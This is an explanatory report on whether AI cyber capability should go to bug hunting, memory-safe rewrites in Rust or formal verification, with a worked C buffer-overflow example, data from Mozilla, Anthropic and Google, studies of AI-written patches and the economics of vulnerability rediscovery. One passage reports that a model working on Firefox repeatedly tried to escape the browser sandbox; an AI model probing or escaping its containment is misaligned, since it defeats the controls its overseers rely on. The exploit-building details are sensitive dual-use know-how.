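# Should AI cyber capability go to finding bugs or to producing proven and memory-safe code?

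## What is the choice between finding bugs, rewriting code and proving it correct?

Most software security problems come from mistakes in code. A mistake is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to make the software do something its owner forbids, such as revealing stored passwords or running the attacker's instructions. Defenders have dealt with vulnerabilities for decades through testing, code review and regular updates. Since about 2025, AI models have become good enough at reading and writing code to do much of this work.

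Defenders can use AI to make software more secure in three ways. Bug hunting means searching existing code for vulnerabilities so that someone can report and patch them. A memory-safe rewrite replaces code in C or C++, two old and widely used languages, with equivalent code in a language (usually Rust) that rules out a large class of mistakes. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification for every input the proof covers. All three need the same models, computers and small group of people who understand the code, so defenders have to decide how to divide them.

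The official US definition of a vulnerability, in NIST's *vulnerability* glossary entry, is wider than the one above because it covers weak security procedures as well as code. Under both definitions, a vulnerability does no harm by itself. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, points out that harm also requires an attacker able to exploit the flaw and a way to reach it. An exploit is the input or program that turns the flaw into an actual breach. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, and it protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. Defenders write exploits too. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that they use them to test whether a patch works, but cautions that a failed exploit does not prove the software is secure.

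### A parser that trusts its input

A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data and works out its structure. For example, a hypothetical parser written in C receives a message of n bytes that contains a name. The first byte gives the length of the name, and the name follows. The parser copies the name into a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) with room for 64 bytes.

```c
int read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t n) {
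    uint8_t name[64];
    size_t len = msg[0];           /* length the sender declares */
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);    /* copy that many bytes */
    ...
}
```

A byte can hold any number from 0 to 255, and this code doesn't check whether the declared length exceeds 64. If the sender declares 200, the copy fills the buffer and then overwrites the next 136 bytes, which may hold data that the rest of the program relies on. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds write.

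The function can also read past the end of a message. Suppose a ten-byte message declares a length of 60. It contains only nine bytes of name, so the function copies another 51 from whatever lies after the message in memory. If the program later sends the name back, those 51 bytes go with it. This out-of-bounds read corrupts nothing, but it can leak secrets. Brown University's edition of the Rust handbook explains that such a read is "undefined behaviour" in C, and that the program may carry on, using memory that does not belong to the data structure.

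Besides out-of-bounds access, the main memory failure is use after free. Programs reserve memory and later release it, or "free" it. If a program uses the old address after that, it reads or writes memory that may now hold something else.

Memory safety is the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory outside the data it is entitled to use. C does not give this guarantee, and a C compiler accepts the function above. Mature projects still contain mistakes like this one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a public dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). One entry, for the office suite LibreOffice, describes a key-length field in a PDF file that causes a write past the end of the key buffer. Another entry describes an unchecked length in the same kind of file. The dashboard also lists use-after-free flaws in the Linux kernel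 and in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

### Finding the flaw and patching it

The standard automated way to find bugs is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. In the example, 191 of the 256 possible values of the first byte are larger than 64, so about three in four random messages would trigger the overwrite. Real parsers are harder to fuzz because the faulty line often runs only under conditions that few random inputs meet.

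An overwrite also does not always crash the program, since the program may not use the damaged bytes for a while. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around memory accesses, then stops the program and reports the error at the first illegal access. AI models can skip the random search and read the code to look for the missing comparison. They can also run the older tools. CSET describes agents that write the code connecting a fuzzer to a library, run the fuzzer, interpret the failures and propose a fix.

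Suppose a bug hunter reports that a message with a declared length of 200 makes the parser overwrite memory. The maintainer adds one line before the copy, which returns an error if `len` is greater than 64. This prevents the overwrite for every input, but the out-of-bounds read remains, because a ten-byte message that declares a length of 60 passes the new check. CSET warns against this sort of "patch the exploit" repair, which blocks one route to a flaw but leaves its root cause. The root cause here is that the parser relies on the length the sender declares. A full repair has to compare that length with the sizes of both the message and the buffer. Another round of fuzzing might well expose the remaining bug, but it might not, and the patch does nothing for other parsers in the same program.

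Bug hunters can't easily know when to stop, either. There are 256^100 possible 100-byte messages, far more than anyone could try. CSET also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide non-trivial properties of arbitrary programs, and notes that this limit applies to AI as much as to older tools. A proof can still establish a property of a particular program, but no general-purpose scanner can be right about all programs.

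Sanitizers also miss logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own intended rules without any memory error. For example, a file server might let one customer open another's documents. Every memory access is legal, so the sanitizer reports nothing. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Finding them requires some idea of what the program is supposed to do.

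### Rewriting the parser in Rust

Rust prevents memory errors partly before the program runs and partly while it runs. For the first part, Rust's *Ownership* page gives three rules: each value has an owner; it can have only one owner at a time; and when the owner goes out of scope (roughly, when the block of code that holds it ends), the program drops the value and releases its memory. Related rules stop a reference to a value from outliving the value. The compiler rejects code that breaks these rules, so code with an ordinary use-after-free error doesn't compile. Many other languages get the same protection from a garbage collector, a background process that reclaims unused memory. Rust has no garbage collector, so it can replace C where speed matters.

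Ownership does not help with the length field, because the compiler can't know what value the sender will put in it. Rust relies instead on bounds checks, which compare a requested position or range in an array with the array's actual size before the program uses it. In a plain Rust version of `read_name`, a declared length of 200 fails the check and the program "panics", meaning it stops with an error instead of writing past the buffer. The ten-byte message that declares 60 also causes a panic. These checks work even if whoever rewrote the code didn't know about either flaw.

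A panic can still crash the program. If the parser runs in a mail server and nothing contains the panic, one malformed message could take the server down, and an attacker could send another as soon as it restarts. A crash does much less harm than a takeover, though it could still be serious in a hospital system. A careful programmer would have the function return an error for a bad length so the server keeps running.

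The guarantee also has a deliberate gap. Some jobs, such as interacting directly with an operating system, need operations that the compiler cannot check, and programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe`. The official Rust handbook lists five extra actions that this code can take: following a raw memory address, calling a function marked unsafe, using a global variable that can change, implementing an unsafe "trait" (a set of behaviours whose promises the compiler cannot verify), and reading the fields of a "union", which stores different kinds of data in the same place. Rust's other rules still apply inside the block, but the programmer is responsible for making these five actions memory-safe. Translating an old C program into Rust therefore adds little memory safety if the entire program is put inside `unsafe`.

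A rewrite also has to do what the old program did. The usual check is differential fuzzing, which feeds the same generated inputs to both programs and compares their behavior. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend the technique for comparing a program with a mathematical model of it, and they stress that it catches some translation errors but doesn't prove the two equivalent. Some differences between the old and new programs are improvements, such as when the old parser overwrites memory on the message that declares 200 and the new one stops.

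### Proving the parser correct

Formal verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Let b be the address where the 64-byte buffer starts. One specification for `read_name` is:

*For every message of n bytes, with 1 ≤ n ≤ N, every address a to which the copy writes satisfies b ≤ a < b + 64.*

The prover chooses the limit N. For the patched function, the proof has two cases. If `len` is greater than 64, the function returns before copying anything. Otherwise, the copy writes at most the addresses from b to b + len − 1, and since `len` is no more than 64, the last of these is no higher than b + 63. This covers every message within the limit without running the program on any of them. For the original function, the proof fails because nothing keeps `len` below 65, and the step that fails shows where the check is missing.

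But the specification covers only writes, so the patched parser satisfies it and still leaks 51 bytes to anyone who sends the ten-byte message. To rule out the leak, somebody has to add to the specification that every read from the message stays within its n bytes. The code then can't be proved correct until it contains the second comparison. As Tolmach and Klaus put it, "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result". The guarantee also holds only when n is at least 1, because an empty message has no first byte to read, so some other part of the program must keep empty messages out.

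On real programs these arguments run to thousands of steps, too many for a person to check reliably. A proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle, is software that checks each step. This automatic checking makes proof an unusually good fit for language models. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if a model hallucinates a bad proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Kleppmann also explains why so few programmers wrote proofs before. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, and for most systems bugs cost less than a proof would.

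A proof's guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be right but is not itself proved. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an ideal in which a verified compiler translates verified source code, and the user need trust only the specification and the proof checker. Most set-ups fall short of this. For example, a proof about C source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler mistranslates the code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes proving properties of the compiled program itself, so that compiler bugs no longer matter. The proof then depends on an accurate mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

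Proofs about real software hold only within bounds, like the N above. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports on a large set of proofs that rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 MB, in single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, on a modelled processor running a modelled Linux. They do not cover bugs elsewhere in the same libraries.

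### Where the next unit of effort should go

Each approach has serious backers. A statement reproduced by LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, supports bug hunting on the grounds that attackers profit from flaws that only months of costly human effort can uncover, so a model that makes every discovery cheap erodes their long-term advantage. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) supports rewrites. In it, the US cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency call memory-safe languages the most comprehensive mitigation for memory flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the standard defences no longer suffice and that defenders need ways to prove code free of bugs.

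None of them wants the other work to stop. The US agencies accept that other languages remain "practical necessities" in places, as ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* reports. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* favours proofs for small, widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, alongside measures that can be applied sooner to larger ones. Anthropic both hunts bugs and writes proofs, and its proof work found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The dispute is over where the next unit of model capability, computing budget and expert attention should go. The answer may well differ between a web browser with millions of lines of code and a small library that unpacks images.

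Four measures help to decide among the three approaches. One is the number of flaws removed per dollar. It counts only flaws removed, because a report that no one acts on protects no one, and the cost has to include paying people to check findings and review changes. The approaches are hard to compare on this measure because a bug hunter can count patches, while a rewrite or a proof also eliminates flaws that nobody had found, and the number of those can only be estimated.

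The options also differ in how long their benefit lasts as attackers get stronger. A patch fixes one flaw, but a later model may find another nearby. If a bounds check or a proof rules out writes past the end of a buffer, a more capable attacker will not find any, as long as the unsafe blocks and the trusted computing base are sound and later changes to the code do not remove the protection.

Speed favors finding and patching bugs, because a patch can be a single line, while rewriting a large program can take years. But patching many bugs is still slow. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched. After a project patches its own code, the fix may take much longer to reach the machines that run it. Proven code also has to reach those machines, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*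 lists adoption among the main barriers to formal verification, along with missing tools and cost.

The last yardstick is how useful each skill is to attackers. Skill at bug hunting is very useful to them. The model behind many of the dashboard's findings also turned Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times in one experiment by Anthropic. A published patch can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. In another test, Anthropic gives a model a vulnerable program and its fix, and has the model build the exploit. Skill at translating C into Rust or writing proofs is less useful to attackers, but it still has some use, since the step where the proof of `read_name` failed showed where the bug was.

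## How well does AI find and fix bugs?

AI models have recently begun to find vulnerabilities faster than people can check and fix them. When Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, first tried to audit its code with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, it got too many false alarms to use the method at scale. But in April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs, most of them found by AI, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the improvement to better models and better ways of running them.

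### How an AI bug hunt works

Mozilla chooses which files and functions to search for bugs using a mix of human judgment and automated signals. It then runs many virtual machines (simulated computers) in parallel, and on each one a model searches a single file. In the core instruction, Mozilla tells the model that there is a bug in this part of the code and asks it to find the bug and build a test case.

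The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that a sender can declare a length greater than the size of a buffer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, used past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody had corrected. To test a hypothesis, the model writes an input that should trigger the failure and runs the program on it. If nothing happens, it can revise the test or drop the idea. In Mozilla's early audits, the models only read the code and didn't run tests.

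After that, the pipeline removes duplicates of known bugs and passes the rest to engineers, who judge how serious each one is, write and review a patch, and test the fixed program. Once all this was in place, Mozilla could easily swap in a new model. The work surrounding the model is harder to transfer to another project, since it depends on each project's code, tools and procedures.

Memory errors suit this process because a sanitizer can confirm them, whatever the program is for. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) attributes the surge of AI findings in browsers and operating systems to this clear "crash or no crash" signal. Logic bugs give no such signal. If the model's test fails, the flaw may be imaginary or the test may be wrong, and the model can't reliably tell which. Czarniak, who writes for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, therefore advises companies to reserve intensive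 AI audits for code where a machine can confirm the result, such as old C and C++ components.

Mozilla also uses the sanitizer to judge severity. It rates a bug as high severity if ordinary browsing could trigger it and the sanitizer reports a memory error such as a use-after-free. Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the bug, so its figures count bugs that might be exploitable. One such bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges.

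### What AI has found so far

The US defense research agency DARPA ran an early public test, the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source programs in which the organizers had planted vulnerabilities. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Google's bug-hunting AI agent, Big Sleep, had already found an exploitable memory flaw in the SQLite database in 2024.

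The number of bugs found by AI grew quickly in 2026. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organizations, then found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find when it publishes them, with as many as 154 under one vulnerability number. The fact that Firefox's public advisory credited Claude with only three numbered vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence that many of the bugs were minor, as SecurityWeek had suspected.

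One of the bugs Mozilla made public was 20 years old, but Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the company had seen. The model's contribution was the number of bugs it found. Mozilla's logs also show that the model tried many times to escape the sandbox by a method that outside researchers had used in earlier years. These attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block the whole method instead of fixing each case.

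Mozilla's work overlapped with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let about 50 partners search their own software with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, and considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'.

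Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. By May 22, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

Maintainers, the people who look after these projects, take a similar view of the severity ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, also doubts the rate of true findings, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate reports (247) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is a little harsh,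 since a maintainer can reject a report much faster than fix a flaw, and another 2,096 reports had no confirmed fix yet. But results can still be poor for individual projects. Of five findings that Mythos reported in the data-transfer tool curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

Google has compared AI with fuzzing on the same code. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) counted the reports from Big Sleep, the AI system, and Fuzzilli, a specialized fuzzer, between April and September 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Both check new code automatically, Fuzzilli around the clock and Big Sleep once a day. Big Sleep filed more reports (441 against 316), but more of Fuzzilli's were classed as vulnerabilities in the bug tracker (178 against 95). After Groß excluded duplicates and reports that led to no fix, Big Sleep was slightly ahead, with 45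 vulnerabilities to 37.

The bugs that the two tools found overlapped by only 25%. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. Either way, each tool finds many flaws that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both tools.

It is still hard to say how much it costs to find a bug with AI. Groß doesn't compare the two systems on cost per bug because Google has put little effort into making Big Sleep cheaper, and neither system is designed to minimize that cost. Mozilla doesn't give costs in its account, but it reports that over 100 people contributed code to the effort. DARPA's $152 was the cost of a contest task and excludes the work of checking reports and reviewing patches in a real project, which may well be the larger expense.

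### Bugs that cause no crash

Since a sanitizer can't confirm logic bugs, Anthropic tested whether its models could find them in other ways. Pogorelec (2026) describes the design in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers took 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026 in SQLite and three libraries that handle images or compression, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and fixed versions gave different results. The model had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run.

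The researchers compared four methods:

- **Agentic code review:** the model reads the code, forms theories about what could be wrong and tests them.
- **Informal correctness proof:** the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code always obeys some rule, and looks for the point where the argument fails.
- **AI-assisted fuzzing:** the model helps write checks for the rule, and a fuzzer supplies the inputs.
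- **Symbolic execution:** an engine treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra, and works out which values would make the program break the rule.

In one version of the test, the model had to work out which rule the program might break, while in the other, the researchers told it the rule.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule (of 21) | Bugs found with the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
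| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic says the simplest methods worked best. The researchers think this is because language models are good at reading code and inferring what its author intended, so they can guess likely mistakes and test them. The symbolic-execution result fits this explanation. When the model knew the rule, it spotted 13 bugs just by reading the source code, but the engine confirmed only two, so adding the engine lost most of them.

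Knowing the rule mattered more than the choice between the two best methods. It raised the number of bugs found with informal proofs from 8 to 21. Maintainers who write down what their code must guarantee could therefore help bug hunters a lot, even if nobody writes a formal proof. Models can also guess at the rules. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers them from Python code and documentation, then tests the code against them on generated inputs.

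The test was lenient in some ways. A real bug hunter has no fixed version to compare against, and a model with 1,000 tries might hit on a difference without understanding the bug. Newer models did much better at code review without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 five, Opus 5.5 thirteen and Mythos 5.2 fifteen. But Antipov (2026) points out in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that part of that rise may be due to memory, since the newer models recall some of the old bugs.

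New discoveries are better evidence, because a model can't have memorized a bug that nobody had reported. The informal-proof method found more than a hundred errors in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. One of these errors dated from 2020 and could give a local user extra privileges. The researchers also found several dozen errors in the Rust compiler and a flaw in macOS that let any local user gain full control. Antipov notes that Apple's newer hardware protections for memory don't stop the macOS flaw. The models found 316 further bugs in old versions of the benchmark projects. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

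### Patching falls behind

In a comment on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), a reader who helps handle the Linux kernel's security mailing list wrote that it used to get two or three reports a week. In 2025 it got about ten a week, and all of the increase was worthless AI output. By March 2026 the list was getting five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. The team had to bring in more maintainers, and it began to see duplicates every day because different people were finding the same bug with slightly different tools.

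Large companies have struggled too. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to fix weaknesses that Mythos had found.

Anthropic's figures show the backlog growing. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches (6%), leaving about 1,500 flaws with no known patch. By about September, the ledger that Garrity examined listed 2,096 reported flaws with no confirmed fix.

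In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and developers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so the count is probably too low. Maintainers also had too much to do. They took two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason is weaker now, though new reports keep arriving and developers have had little time to address the newest ones.

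The backlog also includes unreported flaws. By about September, Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, and Garrity calculated that fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer, because people have to check each one first. In 18 cases, someone else patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's published numbers also conflict, with its dashboard listing 421 patched findings while its ledger listed 202. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the data odd too and, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, criticized the company for withholding details.

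Organizations that own their code and employ people to fix it do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 AI-found bugs in a single release. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Most open-source maintainers are volunteers, and outsiders report bugs to them through a slow private disclosure process. Finding another thousand bugs in an understaffed project may add little protection until somebody pays for the repairs.

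Some of the reports may not be worth the effort. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026), a software testing researcher, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month after personally checking as many as possible. Keles came to wonder whether bugs that billions of people had never run into were very important. That argument is weaker for vulnerabilities, because attackers look for the rare inputs that ordinary users never send.

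### Can AI write the patches?

If people can't write patches fast enough, AI could write them. OpenAI announced Project Daybreak in June 2026, and it includes an effort with partners to "Patch the Planet". But a patch is harder to check than a bug report, because one failing input is enough to show that a flaw exists, while checking a patch means confirming that it closes every route to the flaw and doesn't change the rest of the program's behavior.

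In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities, including ones in Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. All six were recent enough that the models probably hadn't seen the official fixes in training. The researchers varied the instructions and the amount of help. In some runs the model had one attempt, in others it could use a checking tool and try again, and in others it worked freely. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did.

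The success rate was low, and an interview with one of the researchers is titled *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). Models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. The one-line length check in the earlier parser example had the same weakness. Some patches subtly changed the program's behavior. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to do harm or hide a flaw than to fix one.

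That conclusion probably doesn't apply to all patches. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes were complex and touched several parts of the code, so adding a missing one-line check should be easier. The two models also did most of the grading, although each checked the other's work and people reviewed the disagreements. Anthropic has released stronger models since. But the researchers found similar weaknesses outside the experiment, in two patches from the Patch the Planet effort. They recommend that engineers who know the code supervise the work closely.

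Human patches also go wrong, especially when few people have tested them. The Linux developer who described the flood of reports on LWN wrote that flaws handled in secret generally need two fixes, one that works on the developer's machine and another to repair what the first broke for users. Yet organizations have good reason to hurry, because attackers now exploit a vulnerability, on average, seven days before a patch exists, according to a Mandiant estimate cited by Czarniak.

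## Does fixing bugs one by one leave attackers with fewer?

Whether a patch makes an attacker's job harder depends on how many other flaws remain. Security researchers have argued about this for more than twenty years. If vulnerabilities are sparse, defenders who keep searching will eventually fix most of them, and each fix has a fair chance of removing a flaw that an attacker would have used. If vulnerabilities are dense, an attacker who loses one to a patch will find another to use instead.

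### The argument that bug hunting achieves little

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), made the best-known case for the dense view. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Reporting it leads to a patch, but the announcement also tells attackers where the flaw is, and many users are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of the attacks that follow C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, a criminal may find the flaw independently and exploit it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public and causes C_pub as well. If the probability of that rediscovery is r, reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only when:

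r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if the secret attacks would do as much damage as the public ones, r has to be above 50%. In a large pool of flaws, two people will rarely find the same one, so r will be far lower.

To estimate the pool of undiscovered flaws, Rescorla checked whether discoveries slow down as a program ages, as they should if bug hunting is depleting it. Four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, showed no significant slowdown. Rescorla also worked out when 1,391 flaws had entered the code. When the flaws introduced from 1997 to 2000 were grouped by year, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. Even on the reading most favorable to bug hunting, finding half the flaws took about 2.5 years. Rescorla admitted that the data were poor and did not prove bug hunting useless, but suggested moving some of the effort into faster patching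 and better recovery from attacks.

Whelan (2004), replying on the Bugtraq mailing list to an early version of Rescorla's paper, compared its reasoning to that of a sailor who bails out a leaking ship, sees that the water level hasn't dropped, and gives up. The comparison fits a product that keeps gaining new code, but it fits Rescorla's data less well because they followed individual releases, each with a fixed set of flaws. A better objection is that nobody knew how hard people were searching. If it took twice as many people to find the same number of flaws, the flaws were getting harder to find.

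### Old code in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). Rescorla's database was often wrong about when a flaw was introduced, so they traced each flaw through the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They covered fifteen versions over 7.5 years and concentrated on "foundational" flaws, which were already in the code at the start of that period.

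Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that the 87 flaws found by the end were 67.6% of the total, which would leave about 40. The decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, close to Rescorla's most favorable estimate. The study didn't measure effort, so some of the decline could come from people losing interest. Only one of the seven models they tried fit the data well.

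Later studies don't agree either. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. But *Software Security Economics* found no evidence that the rate of vulnerability fixes was falling in Mozilla's software or two Apache web servers. Together these results suggest that defenders can deplete the vulnerabilities in old code that changes little, but that doing so takes years at the pace of human bug hunters.

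### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rescorla's argument depends on r being small, and researchers can estimate r by counting how often people find the same flaw independently. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) checks the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins. Two larger studies followed in 2017. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris) counts duplicate reports of serious flaws in four open-source projects. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, for the RAND Corporation) uses a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no public patch.

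| Study | Flaws studied | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | 10.8% |
| | 472 in Firefox | 14.0% |
| | 352 in Android | 21.9% |
| | 57 in OpenSSL | 3.5% |
| Ablon and Bogart | over 200 in a private collection | 5.7% within a year |

The RAND figure depends heavily on how much time is allowed for rediscovery. CyberScoop reports that it was 0.87% after 90 days, the customary deadline for a fix, and 40% after 14 years. In Chrome and Android, by contrast, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

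The two 2017 studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which two parties reported the same flaw to its developer. Many of those flaws were probably easy to find, and Google's automated fuzzer was sometimes one of the finders. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a skilled team had already turned into working exploits, and asked how many had since become public. Harder flaws probably have fewer finders. Data that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, fit this explanation. In the most severe category, 16.9% of flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% in the next.

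Both figures are rough. Few people report a flaw once a patch is public, so Herr and colleagues probably missed some rediscoveries. OpenSSL's records, for instance, credit only one of the two teams that found the Heartbleed bug within days of each other. The RAND collection is small and secret, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that it may not be typical.

If the collection does resemble an intelligence agency's, an agency with 100 secret exploits would lose only about six in a year to other people's discoveries. Exploits in the collection had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. Bug hunting by humans therefore did little to disarm the most capable attackers. It probably did more against criminals who look for easier flaws with common tools. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) concludes from rediscovery rates in Chromium (the open-source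 basis of Chrome) and Firefox that finding and patching flaws does make it harder for attackers to find them.

### A simple model of the attacker's chances

Suppose a program contains N exploitable flaws, and an attacker who studies it has the same probability p of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing a particular flaw is 1 − p, so the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^N. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is therefore:

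1 − (1 − p)^N

| Flaws remaining (N) | Weaker attacker (p = 0.02) | Stronger attacker (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 1 | 2% | 20% |

If the attacker's tools stay the same, removing 90 of the 100 flaws lowers the chance of a successful search from 87% to 18%. But if the tools become ten times better in the meantime, the chance with ten flaws left is 89%. Even with only one flaw left, it is 20%, slightly higher than it was for ten flaws with the old tools. When p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on N × p, the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find, so defenders have to cut N about as fast as attackers raise p.

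A tenfold rise in p is plausible. In Anthropic's test on old logic bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found about 5% of the bugs through code review without hints, and Mythos 5.2 found 71%, though the newer model may have memorized some of them.

Fixing only some of the flaws still helps somewhat against the stronger attacker, who would find about 20 if 100 remained but only two if ten did. That difference matters when an attack needs several flaws in a row, such as one to corrupt the browser's memory and another to escape its sandbox. It also matters when attackers must replace exploits that defenders have discovered. But if a single flaw is enough, the protection shrinks as tools improve. A method that brings N to zero for a whole kind of flaw, as bounds checks can for out-of-bounds writes, protects against that kind whatever the value of p.

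### When defenders and attackers search alike

Some real flaws are easier to find than others, and patching helps defenders far more when it fixes the ones attackers would have found. Suppose that 10 of the 100 flaws are easy, with an 11% chance each that the attacker finds them, and the other 90 are hard, with a 1% chance each. The average is still 2%, and the attacker's chance of finding at least one is still about 87%. Fixing ten of the hard flaws lowers that chance only to 86%, while fixing the ten easy ones lowers it to 60%.

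AI probably increases this overlap, because attackers and defenders can use the same or similar models. In 2005, Ozment listed similar tools as one cause of rediscovery. A member of the Linux kernel's security list says it now gets duplicate reports every day, which never happened before. In the network program dnsmasq, OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified vulnerable code corresponding to four of the six flaws fixed in one 2026 release. But the overlap is far from complete. It was only 25% between Google's Big Sleep and Google's fuzzer, and developers had missed 40% of the extra bugs that Anthropic's models found in old versions of its benchmark projects.

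Overlap also makes a backlog of reported but unpatched flaws more dangerous than it would have been when rediscovery was rare. If a defender can find a flaw with a widely available model this week, an attacker may find it next week, before anyone has read the defender's report. In the discussion on LWN, the kernel list member predicted that embargoes, during which developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, would probably disappear because there is little point in hiding what others can find instantly.

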